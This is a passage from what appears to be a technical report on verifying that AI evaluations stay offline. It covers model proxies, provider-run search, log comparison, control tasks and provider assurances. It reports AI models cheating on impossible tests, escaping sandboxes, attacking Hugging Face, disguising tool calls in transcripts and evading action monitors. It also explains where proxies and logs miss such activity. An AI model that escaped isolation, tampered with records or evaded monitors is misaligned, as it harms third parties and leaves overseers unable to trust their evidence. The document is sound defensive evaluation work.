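All the tasks in a set share one Middleman token, so individual tasks cannot have their own rules. When the restriction applies, the token lacks permission to use provider-run web tools and content references. If an evaluator marks one task as strict in a set that otherwise runs at the standard level, that task gets a stricter sandbox, but its requests to the provider have the same permissions as those of the other tasks. Hawk displays a warning about this at launch. Evaluators can avoid the problem by running the strict tasks as a separate set.

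Hawk uses its standard level unless the operator has chosen strict. An evaluator who knows only that a test "ran on Hawk" therefore cannot conclude that Middleman blocked provider-run search. They would also need to know the settings of that installation and that run.

Turning on the restriction can break existing evaluations. While the restriction is off, Middleman logs each request from a restricted run that would need the permission. Operators can search these entries before turning the restriction on to see which restricted runs would start to fail.

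If Hawk cannot read the operator's setting when someone launches an affected run, the launch fails, so a fault in the settings service does not leave the run unprotected. An outdated copy of Middleman is more dangerous because it forwards the requests even though the permission is missing. METR tells operators to update the relevant services before enabling the restriction. It would also be sensible to send a test request that Middleman should refuse.

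### Passing domain limits on to the provider

Prime Intellect's evaluation software, verifiers, can allow limited web access instead of blocking it entirely. *verifiers v1* describes an interception server that sits between the agent's environment and the inference API and does much the same job as a model proxy. The server can record the run as it happens, set options that an agent does not expose, and rewrite the results of provider-run tools.

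Because agents use different formats, the server supports OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses formats and Anthropic's Messages format, and converts all three into one internal form. This lets evaluators write tasks and scoring rules once and use them with different agents. In evaluations, the server was originally meant to pass on requests and answers unchanged, so that it would not affect the agent's behaviour.

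According to Prime Intellect, version 0.3.1 began applying an evaluator's lists of permitted and blocked domains to the interception server as well as the sandbox, to restrict what the provider can reach. For a provider-run search tool, verifiers adds the permitted domains to the request and relies on the provider to enforce them. For a file or image given by its web address, verifiers itself checks the domain and removes blocked addresses before sending the request.

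This lets the evaluator apply one domain list to several routes. If a task permits only a software library's documentation site, the same limit applies to commands in the sandbox, the provider's search and files that the provider loads. By contrast, Hawk's domain lists cover only the sandbox, and Middleman either forwards requests for provider-run tools without domain limits or refuses them.

Prime Intellect also reports that Meridian Labs, which helps develop Inspect, made similar fixes in Inspect 0.3.255 and in version 0.2.70 of Inspect SWE, a package for running coding agents such as Claude Code in Inspect. Evaluators who test coding agents should check the versions of both packages. They also have to check which provider-run tools the configuration permits, because a run can use the fixed versions and still not be offline.

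Evaluators who serve an open-weight model themselves can also apply limits in the serving software. TensorRT LLM has disabled remote loading by default since version 1.3.0rc15, and NVIDIA Dynamo since 1.4.0. vLLM has offered an optional list of permitted media domains since 0.11.0, and SGLang since 0.5.18. Because these evaluators control the server, they can check that it enforces the limits.

### Refusing or filtering

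#### Reliance on the provider

A proxy can block web search by rejecting requests that enable it. This doesn't rely on the provider's domain filter, because the provider never receives the request. If the proxy instead allows search and adds a domain list, it can check only that it sent the right list. It may not detect when the provider ignores the list or interprets it differently.

Such differences occur, for example, in how Anthropic's search and page retrieval tools treat an entry that names part of a site. *Friction*, one tester's notes on search tools, reports a different problem with OpenAI's domain filter. The API rejected every request that used a field from OpenAI's documentation, so the tester had to remove the field and switch from the preview search tool to the current one. An error like this at least shows that the filter isn't working. A proxy that translates one domain list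 for several providers needs a test for each provider.

Checking content references in the proxy reduces this reliance, but the proxy can check only the address in the request. A permitted website may redirect the provider to another site or change the file between runs. The evaluator can avoid both problems by downloading approved material beforehand and sending it inline, so that the provider has nothing to load and every run receives the same data.

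#### Lost features and changed tests

Refusing requests for provider-run features rules out any test in which the model is supposed to use the provider's search. It can also break tasks that don't involve the web. For example, a harness may upload a large file once and refer to it by ID to save time, but Middleman's restriction rejects those references. The evaluator then has to send the file inline with each request or leave the restriction off for the whole evaluation set.

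Losing these features matters more in tests of a finished product. A coding agent that normally searches for documentation may perform worse when the proxy refuses its searches, and the score will reflect its performance without one of its usual tools. That is appropriate for an offline test, but evaluators should disclose it when they publish the result.

Filtering a request keeps more features available than refusing it, but can change the task without the evaluator noticing. If a proxy removes the address of an image and forwards the rest, the model may receive a question about a picture it cannot see, and a wrong answer could look like a lack of ability. Refusing the whole request produces an error that the evaluator can find and correct. A filtering proxy should therefore record every change it makes, and the evaluator should exclude or rerun the affected tasks.

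#### Upkeep

Both approaches need maintenance as APIs change. Each provider has its own names for tools, content types and settings, and the names can vary between versions of the same API. Middleman, for example, accepts requests in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's formats, so its rules have to cover all three.

If METR doesn't update Middleman after a provider introduces a new content type, restricted runs that use that type fail. A filtering proxy that forwards a new field it doesn't recognise may let the provider load something the evaluator meant to block. It can avoid this by refusing everything it doesn't recognise, as Middleman does with content types. The domain lists then apply only to features that the proxy's developers have examined.

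Refusal is the better choice for a dangerous-capability test that is supposed to be offline. The provider's search has no legitimate role in such a test, and a failed task does much less harm than an undetected leak. Filtering suits tests that need a few websites and can tolerate some reliance on the provider. It is a poor way to hide benchmark answers, since a permitted site may contain a copy of them.

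### What a proxy cannot see

A proxy has access only to the request and the answer, not to what happens in between. It cannot detect a system prompt that the provider adds, a lower numerical precision, or an undisclosed safeguard that weakens the answer. If the provider uses another model without reporting it, the answer may look normal. The proxy also cannot check what the provider stores after answering.

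The proxy also cannot fully monitor permitted tools. It cannot check Anthropic's encrypted search results for a benchmark's answers. It could ask for OpenAI's full list of sources with every request, but it would still rely on OpenAI to report them accurately.

Settings on the provider's side can also affect a run without appearing in its requests. Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, includes search in its standard tools, so a check designed for plain model requests might find no declared tool even though search is available. The proxy should refuse API addresses that its developers have not examined, even if it can read the request.

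The proxy's own records may have gaps. By default, Middleman logs the user, model, token count and size of each request, but not the text, so an operator who wants to examine a request later has to enable full logging beforehand. Middleman also drops log entries if recording them would delay a request. It counts the losses and has alarms for most kinds, but METR notes that a software update can lose a few entries without triggering an alarm. A missing entry is therefore only weak evidence that a run did not send a request.

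The proxy does not record requests that bypass it. METR documents a configuration in which a run contacts the provider directly with the evaluator's own provider key, so Middleman's rules do not apply. Hawk leaves the runner's network open, so custom code there could also call another model or a search service. An evaluator who wants Middleman to be the only route to a model has to check the run's configuration and the code in the runner, or restrict the runner's network separately.

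## How evaluators can check whether isolation held

A model proxy captures only part of a run, so an evaluator who wants to describe a test as offline also needs evidence from other sources. Evaluators have to plan how to collect much of this evidence before the run, because no one can recover logs that the software didn't keep.

### Reading back the settings before a run

Evaluators should check the settings in force, because defaults and overrides can make them differ from those in the task file. Forkast, a news site, reports that when the company Frontier Security tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with Inspect, the model got online through a leak in the sandbox. The cause is disputed. Inspect's network restrictions depend on its configuration, and by default it runs tool calls without a sandbox. A saved copy of the settings in force would help settle such a dispute.

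Evaluators who use Hawk have to check isolation by hand. METR states that Hawk does not yet test the sandbox for escapes before a run, or automatically validate the configuration before a cybersecurity evaluation. METR tells evaluators to generate the final sandbox settings and confirm that they permit only the intended domains, address ranges and broader groups of destinations. If the sandbox reaches the web through Hawk's egress proxy, the domain list in those settings is empty even when the run permits several sites, and the permitted sites are listed in a separate network policy. Hawk's standing guarantees cover only its Kubernetes sandboxes, so evaluators who use Docker or a cloud sandbox service have to verify isolation there separately.

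To check the provider's side, the evaluator can capture the first complete request that the proxy forwards and check it for provider-run tools, content references, optional headers and IDs of stored material. Checking the task file alone is not enough, because a harness or coding agent may add its own search tool. The evaluator has to record account settings separately.

A short probe from inside the sandbox is a useful addition, but it should try to load a page, not just open a connection. In some of Hawk's network modes, the egress proxy accepts a connection before it has reached the outside host, so a port scan finds every port open. A probe that only opens a connection could therefore report access to a host the sandbox cannot reach.

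If the settings leave a route open, the model could have used it, but the settings don't show whether it did. Closed settings are evidence of what the evaluator requested at that moment. They don't show whether every component applied them, whether anything changed later, or what the provider's servers did.

### Control tasks

A control task is one that the model can solve only with information from outside the test. For example, the evaluator might put a random 12-character code on a web page and ask the model for it. With 36 possible characters in each position, there are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ codes, so a correct answer is practically proof that outside information reached the model. It does not show how, because the code could have come through the sandbox, the harness or the provider, or from a file left by an earlier run.

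Different routes need different control tasks. A search tool won't find a page missing from its index, so the control for search should be a question about a public fact that is newer than the model's training data and hard to guess. The control for page retrieval should include the page's address, because Anthropic's retrieval tool, for example, loads only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

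AISI accidentally ran something close to a control task when a setup error made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an external service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage and leaked no information.

An impossible task may push a model to use a route that it would not use in an ordinary test. This helps evaluators detect the route, but the success rate on control tasks may overstate how often the ordinary tasks were affected. Using the route also creates a risk to real systems, so someone should watch these runs live and be able to stop them.

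#### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that each run has the same chance p of solving the control task and that the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 60 failures, the exact bound is 4.9%. If the true success rate were higher, 60 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

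| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing a leak that succeeds in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

If a leak affects 1% of runs, a pilot of 20 runs would miss it about four times out of five. At the same rate, the model would have outside help in about ten of 1,000 attempts at the real tasks. Ten successes could matter a good deal in a test where the model otherwise almost never succeeds.

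The bound applies only to the conditions of the pilot. Evaluators often limit the model's reasoning or number of steps in pilots to save money. But a leak like the one Prime Intellect reported, in which the model wrote its own requests to the inference API, may appear only when the model has time to try several approaches. Suppose a pilot has 50 runs at low effort and ten at high effort, and the leak works in 10% of high-effort runs and never at low effort. The pilot would have a 35% chance of missing the leak. If it missed the leak, the evaluator might report a bound of 4.9% from all 60 runs, although the ten high-effort runs support a bound of 25.9%.

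The runs also have to be independent. If the harness's output cache supplied 60 copies of one attempt, the evaluator has only one failure, and the bound is 95%. Sixty real attempts on the same afternoon are better, but they still share that day's account settings and provider software.

Even a valid bound limits only how often the model solves the control task, and a model may reach the web but fail to find the code. The evaluator can measure how often this happens by running the same task with search switched on. If the model then succeeds 80% of the time, a 4.9% bound on successes means that up to about 6.1% of runs could have had web access. The true figure may be higher, since a model is more likely to use a tool that the request offers than a route it has to discover.

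### Marked pages

A marked page is a web page on the evaluator's own server, with an address that appears in only one run. The server logs every visit, so the evaluator can detect outside access even when the model never uses what it found. A control task would miss that access.

The visitor's network address helps identify the route. According to METR, traffic from Hawk's sandboxes reaches the internet through one shared public address, so a visit from that address suggests that the request came from the evaluator's own systems. A visit from one of the provider's addresses suggests a provider-run tool or a content reference. The unique web address rules out most chance visits by search engines, but a colleague who clicks the link while reading the log will also produce a visit. A visit proves only that something loaded the page, so the evaluator still needs the transcript to find out whether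 the text reached the model.

The absence of visits is weaker evidence, because the model may have used other pages, or the provider may have answered from a stored copy without contacting the site. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) suggests also planting distinctive strings, called canaries, in the answer key. If a string that the evaluator created after the model's training appears in a transcript, the model almost certainly saw the key during the test. But a model can read the key without repeating the string, and the copy in the search results may be encrypted, as it is in Anthropic's web search.

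### Comparing the records after a run

After the run, the evaluator can compare the transcript with the proxy's log and the provider's usage records, using request IDs to match entries. In October 2026, UK AISI added the necessary fields to Inspect, which now logs the provider's ID for each request, including retries, and keeps the response headers. Hawk attaches job and attempt IDs to its model requests, so an operator can trace an entry in Middleman's log to one attempt at one task.

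| Mismatch | What could have gone wrong | Harmless explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy logged a request that is missing from the transcript | The agent sent a request that the harness did not record | A retry, or a request to a scoring model |
| The provider recorded a request that is missing from the proxy's log | The request bypassed the proxy | The proxy lost the entry, or another team uses the same account |
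| The transcript contains a request that is missing from the proxy's log | The run bypassed the proxy, or the agent altered the transcript | The proxy lost the entry, or the harness reused a saved answer |
| The provider counted far more input tokens than the request contained | The provider added search results, a file or an earlier conversation | A long hidden system prompt, or a different way of counting |
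| The provider charged for a tool that the evaluator had not allowed | A provider-run tool was active | Another run on the same account used the tool |

Suppose the transcript lists 1,000 requests, the proxy's log 1,012 and the provider's records 1,015. The request IDs show that nine of the proxy's 12 extra requests were retries, which leaves three to explain. The three that only the provider recorded are more worrying because they may have bypassed the proxy. Using a separate provider key for each test would rule out other teams as the source. Comparing only the totals can miss discrepancies because a missing request and an extra one cancel out.

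If every ID matches, the evaluator has good evidence that no unrecorded requests used that key. The evaluator still can't be certain what happened within each request. For example, a provider can run several searches during one request, and the evaluator learns of them only if the provider itemises them. Requests made with another key or through another company's service would not appear in these records.

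#### Gaps in the logs

Some mismatches come from the logging software. Until version 0.3.282, released on 19 October 2026, Inspect undercounted usage when one call to a provider involved several billed requests. Version 0.3.286, released nine days later, fixed a fault that let an agent's commands bypass transcript recording. An evaluator comparing records from an older run should therefore check which version of Inspect produced them.

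Hawk also has limits. METR says Middleman's traffic log has included token counts only since 18 September 2026. Middleman's cost estimates leave out the price of provider-run tools, so they won't include a search that the provider bills for. Middleman marks such estimates as incomplete, but it also does this when a connection drops or when there are several other kinds of charge.

If Middleman drops even one log entry, an alarm usually goes off. The alarm appears on a dashboard but doesn't notify anyone, so the evaluator has to check the dashboard.

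The sandbox's egress proxy keeps another log. METR warns that this log "can lose records", so an empty log does not prove that the sandbox sent nothing. The proxy records refused requests only up to a limit, and Hawk's usual log command omits the proxy's log, so an operator has to retrieve it from an archive. Some sandboxes with access to the whole internet have no egress proxy and therefore no log of this kind. METR notes that the blocking does not depend on the log, so a lost record does not indicate that a forbidden request got through.

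### Reading transcripts when the reasoning is missing

A transcript that contains a search for the benchmark's name or a passage from the answer key is strong evidence of a leak. A clean transcript is weaker evidence that isolation held, even after a careful review. AISI revised its automated transcript monitor several times and tested it on cheating examples that people had identified, but it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

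The agent may also have altered the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the sandbox of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Angulo and colleagues cite an investigation by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators estimated that agents had deliberately disguised tool calls in more than 7% of the transcripts studied. The tampering they found was small in scale and easy to spot, and they thought subtler cases would probably have surfaced, but they could not rule out tampering that left no trace. Singh and colleagues include attacks on the evidence in their threat model for the same reason. The best protection is a log that the agent cannot reach, such as the provider's usage records or the server logs for a marked page.

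Raw reasoning helps because it may show where a model got an answer. In logs examined by Han and colleagues, for example, a search agent abandoned its own answer for a leaked one. If the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, it may leave this out. If the provider returns no reasoning, the reviewer has only the model's actions and final answer, which may not reveal the source, since a content reference or a saved conversation may have supplied the answer without a tool call.

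Raw reasoning may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports AISI's figures on how well models solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A correct answer without working used to be a fair reason to suspect that a model had looked it up, but with a model like Astra it may reflect ability.

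AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused 64% of the time, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The result shows the risk of reviewing actions alone, but it does not measure how much a summary of the model's reasoning would help. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models' reasoning will become a poorer basis for monitoring as models grow more capable.

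### Recording the result as a type of contamination

Contamination means that a model got information about the answers other than by using the ability under test. In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues proposed classifying contamination by the safeguard it defeats.

| Type | What reaches the model | What can stop it | A safeguard it gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, through training data | Keeping the questions private | None in this scheme |
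| Derivative | The material on which someone based the question, through training data | Tracking sources, or writing questions that combine several | Keeping the questions private |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks about, through training data | Asking about events still unresolved when training ended | Tracking sources |
| Distributional | Many questions of the same pattern, through training data | Changing details or generating new questions | Writing new questions after training ended |
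| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolation, removing answers from the environment, reviewing transcripts | Every safeguard against contaminated training data |

Provider-run leaks are acquired contamination. Angulo and colleagues divide this type into three levels: the answer is already in the test environment, the model retrieves it from the web, or the model defeats the isolation around the test. They do not discuss provider-run tools by name, but an answer from a provider's web search fits the second level best. A saved conversation or a reused code container fits better in the first, where Angulo and colleagues also place storage that persists between runs. A model that found a way past a working proxy would be at the third level.

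The scheme's safeguards fit provider-run search less well. Angulo and colleagues call network isolation the main control against retrieval, but isolating the sandbox does not stop the provider's search. Their disclosure form also lets an evaluator mark retrieval as not applicable if the run had no network path. An evaluator who considered only the sandbox might choose that entry, even though the connection to the inference API is a network path.

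Evaluators fill in the form for each published score, because acquired contamination can affect one run of a benchmark and not the next. For each type of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Acquired contamination counts as controlled only if every applicable level is controlled, and the third level requires monitoring the boundary from outside the run. In one worked example, the network was off and the evaluator had reviewed the transcripts, but nobody had monitored the boundary, so the entry for acquired contamination is "unknown".

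Few published evaluations provide this information. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. In 21 of the documents, the model could have obtained answers through some channel. Eight of these mentioned the isolation conditions, and only one described them fully, although a statement about any one control, such as network restrictions or transcript review, was enough to qualify. The count is rough because the coders often disagreed about whether the category applied. Depending on how one resolves their disagreements, the share of documents with a full description could be from 0% to 45%.

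## What a provider can guarantee to an outside evaluator

An evaluator can detect many leaks using logs and control tasks, but these give only indirect evidence of what the provider's servers did during a request. The provider can offer more direct evidence, ranging from documentation to a copy of the model itself. The table lists these assurances roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is not strict because the strength of some assurances varies. For example, the value of a visit to the provider's offices depends on how much the provider lets the visitors see.

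| Assurance | What the provider offers | Who can check it | What remains on trust | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | A description of normal behaviour | Anyone with API access, in part | Undocumented behaviour and later changes | Yes, such as Anthropic's list of stored data |
| Account settings | An API that refuses certain features | The evaluator, with test requests | That the setting covers every feature | In part, such as Anthropic's mode for health data |
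| Contract terms | A legal obligation, often about data | Mostly the provider itself | Compliance, unless a breach comes to light | Yes, such as zero data retention |
| Dedicated endpoint | One model with fixed features | The evaluator, in part | Which model and software really run | By private arrangement, such as METR's access to unreleased models |
| Server-side logs | A record of what the servers did | The evaluator, by comparing logs | That the record is complete | In part, such as Anthropic's telemetry export |
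| Attestation | Signed evidence of which software is running | Anyone who knows what the software should be | The hardware, and anything outside the measurement | Not yet something to count on; OpenAI is exploring it |
| Supervised work on the premises | Internal data and conversations with staff | The visitors | Whatever the provider leaves out | Case by case, such as METR's visits to OpenAI |
| Weights on the evaluator's machines | The model itself | The evaluator | That customers get the same model | For open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |

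### Documentation and account settings

Documentation is easy to get, and an evaluator can test some of it by sending a request that the API is supposed to reject. Much of the rest describes what happens inside the provider, which outsiders can't observe. Pages from the same company can also differ. An Anthropic help page warns that prompt caching may override zero data retention, while Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists caching as eligible for it. An evaluator who read only one of these pages might describe the terms wrongly.

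An account setting is a stronger guarantee if the API enforces it. Anthropic has a mode for organisations that handle patient data under HIPAA, a US health-privacy law. In this mode, the API returns an error if a request includes code execution, page retrieval, an uploaded file or a remote connector. Once the mode is on, an administrator cannot turn it off. It still permits basic web search, so it would not keep a test offline, but it shows that Anthropic can already block whole features for one organisation. A similar setting for evaluators would also have to block web search and content references. Evaluators could check the setting with one test request for each feature.

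### What zero data retention covers

According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Zero data retention replaces these defaults. OpenAI promises it to eligible customers, subject to approval, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and Anthropic offers a similar arrangement through its sales team.

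An outside evaluator can hardly verify these guarantees, because the API's answers look the same whether or not the provider keeps a copy. A contract gives the evaluator a legal claim if the provider breaks it, but the evaluator has to discover the breach before using that claim.

Coverage also depends on which features a request uses.

| Feature | Anthropic, under zero data retention | OpenAI, under zero data retention |
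|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Covered | Covered, and the API ignores an instruction to store the response |
| Web search | Covered, unless the tool filters results with code | The request is covered, but outside services that receive data follow their own policies |
| Code execution | Not covered; container data can remain for 30 days | Files remain until the container expires or the caller deletes it |
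| Uploaded files | Not covered; they remain until deletion or expiry | Not covered; they remain until deletion or expiry |
| Remote connectors | Not covered; Anthropic's standard policy applies | The remote server's own policy applies |
| Saved conversations | Not covered; Managed Agents transcripts remain until deletion | Not covered; they remain until deletion |
| Batches of requests | Not covered; 29 days | Not covered; they remain until deletion |
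| Prompt cache | Covered; the states stay in memory until they expire | Encrypted states can remain on the local machine for 24 hours |

Anthropic accepts requests that use features outside the agreement, and each feature's own retention policy applies to its data. An evaluator who adds web search to an Inspect task can therefore lose coverage without seeing an error. For recent Claude models, Inspect defaults to a version of web search that filters results with code, which the agreement does not cover.

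Google's terms for search are less favourable. In the Gemini Developer API, Google approves zero data retention for individual projects and removes prompts, responses and identifying details before it logs a request. But if the request uses Google Search, Google stores the prompt, its context and the output for 30 days, and the customer cannot switch this off. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives a limit of three days for its business platform, where stored queries are not linked to a customer. Google could therefore keep a private test question for up to three days or for 30 days, depending on the service the evaluator used.

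There are also exceptions for particular models and content. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and their predecessors back to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it expressly authorises an exception. If its automated safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention from a customer for a particular model, with written notice, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. These exceptions probably matter more to evaluators of dangerous capabilities than to most customers, because these evaluators often want to test the strongest models and their prompts can look like misuse.

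#### Confidentiality without isolation

Zero data retention limits what the provider keeps after it has answered. It doesn't isolate an evaluation, which requires limiting what the provider's servers can reach while they produce the answer. Suppose a model uses Anthropic's basic search tool to find the solution to a private puzzle, then submits it. The score is invalid even if Anthropic then deletes the prompt and response as agreed. Some of the question may also have left Anthropic's systems, since websites can keep the addresses that Anthropic's retrieval tool requested from them.

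A zero data retention agreement can make a leak harder to investigate, because the provider cannot later supply text it has deleted. An evaluator under such an agreement therefore needs to keep its own complete record.

OpenAI turns off response storage for these customers, so a later run generally can't continue from an earlier run's stored response. But separate runs can still share files and saved conversations, which OpenAI keeps.

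#### METR's label for each route

METR records whether each route in Middleman has zero data retention. An administrator sets this value by hand, as with the labels for raw reasoning, but Middleman treats routes it discovers automatically as not covered. Some providers report their retention settings through administrative interfaces, but METR points out that those settings describe an organisation, project or endpoint. Whether a request is covered also depends on the credentials, workspace and features that the route uses.

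The difference matters because one organisation can have several settings. OpenAI lets a project opt out of the organisation's retention control. Anthropic lets a customer turn on 30-day retention in one workspace, for example to use Fable 5.2, while the other workspaces keep zero data retention. In Middleman, a label for a model on OpenRouter does not apply to the same model on the developer's own API, because a different company receives the data.

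Hawk can require that any model used to review certain transcripts after the original test have zero data retention. If an administrator has labelled the reviewing model's route incorrectly, Hawk may still send those transcripts to a provider that stores them.

### Dedicated endpoints

A provider could give an evaluator a separate API address that serves a single version of a model, without fallbacks or provider-run tools. The evaluator could then run a whole test under one set of conditions instead of checking every request for new features.

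Providers already offer parts of such a guarantee. OpenAI offers dated versions of some models, such as one of GPT-5.5 from 23 April 2026. A dated name limits the guarantee to one version of the model, but doesn't by itself fix the tools, hidden instructions or safety classifiers around it. OpenAI also has regional API addresses that keep processing of supported requests in the United States or Europe. A provider could similarly offer an address where it blocks its own tools for every request.

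Evaluators of unreleased models already have private arrangements with providers. Middleman has separate credentials for Anthropic's models before their release, and OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards. Separate access does not show that the provider has frozen every feature. An evaluator can test the endpoint by sending requests it should refuse, but still has to trust the provider about which weights and software it uses to run a closed model.

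### Logs from the provider

The provider's own logs can cover events that the API response leaves out. Anthropic has a beta feature that exports telemetry (timed records of software operations) to a service the customer chooses, which then holds the records outside Anthropic. An evaluator could compare them with the proxy's log and the transcript.

Other new systems leave copies of the data with the customer for a different purpose, which is detecting misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a programme in which activity data can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys and audit logging. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also checks for misuse across related requests. OpenAI learns the type of suspected activity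 but does not receive the text.

Both systems address a conflict between privacy and monitoring, but a log designed to detect misuse may not include every outside connection. Anthropic also offers some organisations "access transparency" audit logs, which cover access to customer data, not the model's access to the web.

Evaluators can test a provider's log by creating events it should record. For example, they might send 100 requests, ten of which use a permitted search tool, and check that all ten searches appear. If two are missing, a log that shows no searches in another run is weak evidence that none occurred. If all ten appear, evaluators have good evidence that the provider records ordinary searches, but the test could still miss a component that bypasses the logging system.

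### Attestation of the serving software

Attestation could replace some of this trust with evidence from the provider's hardware. In a common design, the process works as follows:

1. Before each piece of software starts, trusted hardware or firmware computes its hash, which changes if the software changes.
2. The hardware combines the hashes in order. If c is the next component, R is the value so far and H is the hash function, the new value is H(R, H(c)). Changing, adding or reordering a component changes the final value, called the measurement.
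3. The evaluator sends a new random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.
4. The hardware signs a report with the measurement, the random number and a public key for the encrypted connection. The signing key stays inside the chip.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, checks the random number, and compares the measurement with the value for software that someone has examined.
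6. The evaluator sends test requests only over a connection tied to the public key in the report. Otherwise, the provider could obtain a valid report from one machine and answer from another.

If the measurement also includes the model's weights, an evaluator could use attestation to check that a closed model had the same weights in two tests, without receiving the weights. Statistical tests cannot establish this. The check would reveal whether the provider had put a different model under an old name or changed the numerical precision of the stored weights.

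But a correct measurement identifies a program without showing that the program is harmless. If the approved software included a client for the provider's search service, the report would be genuine and the model could still search the web. Removing the search client wouldn't be enough if the program could pass the model's tool calls to another server, because the report doesn't cover that server. A firewall outside the measured software could also change without affecting the measurement.

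To support a claim that the model had no outside connection, someone would have to examine the program's source code and confirm that it produces the measured software. The measurement would also have to cover the network rules, or another attested machine would have to enforce them. The same applies to settings that the program loads after it starts, and to every other machine that can read the request. Even then, the evaluator relies on the chip maker and on the hardware resisting tampering by a provider with physical access to it.

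In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that technologies such as attestation can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, calls the field an open area of exploration and lists trust boundaries, incidents and software updates among its challenges. Updates would be a particular problem for evaluators because each new version of the serving software has a new measurement. Someone would have to examine every version or accept the provider's description of what had changed.

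### METR's six days at OpenAI

An evaluator can see much more on the provider's premises, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows. After agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, investigated the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits.

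OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the planned repairs. It therefore produced detailed evidence about what the agents had done, but no assurance that OpenAI's isolation would work in future.

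#### What the investigators could see

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity classifiers to analyse the material, and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

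METR could not query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. It also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR found no sign of redaction.

By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR's checks suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI later estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a larger set, which it selected with a simple search for transcripts that mentioned the agents' main message board.

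METR tested the larger set by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and linked six more to an agent in the set. With one miss in 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents is about 4.7%. This test is a much better reason to trust that a dataset is complete than the provider's word, and evaluators could use the same method on other logs.

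The investigators also depended on one of OpenAI's own models. They had too much material to read in full, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found several errors in the agents' work and expected that others remained. They did not notice the agents lying, but could not rule it out.

#### How METR disclosed the redactions

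METR had secured the right to describe the scope and main terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. METR marked redactions in the text where the two sides could agree on how to describe them. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets.

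For the remaining redactions, the report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is more useful than a general notice that the company reviewed the text, because the investigators give their own judgement of what the redactions concealed, although readers cannot check it. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its wish not to discourage future invitations affected drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

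METR's drafts gave it some leverage. Early versions said that the data might be incomplete, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to address such limitations. Where no law requires access, a provider that wants a favourable or at least a confident report has a reason to supply missing evidence, as long as the evaluator is free to publish what is missing.

### Running the weights independently

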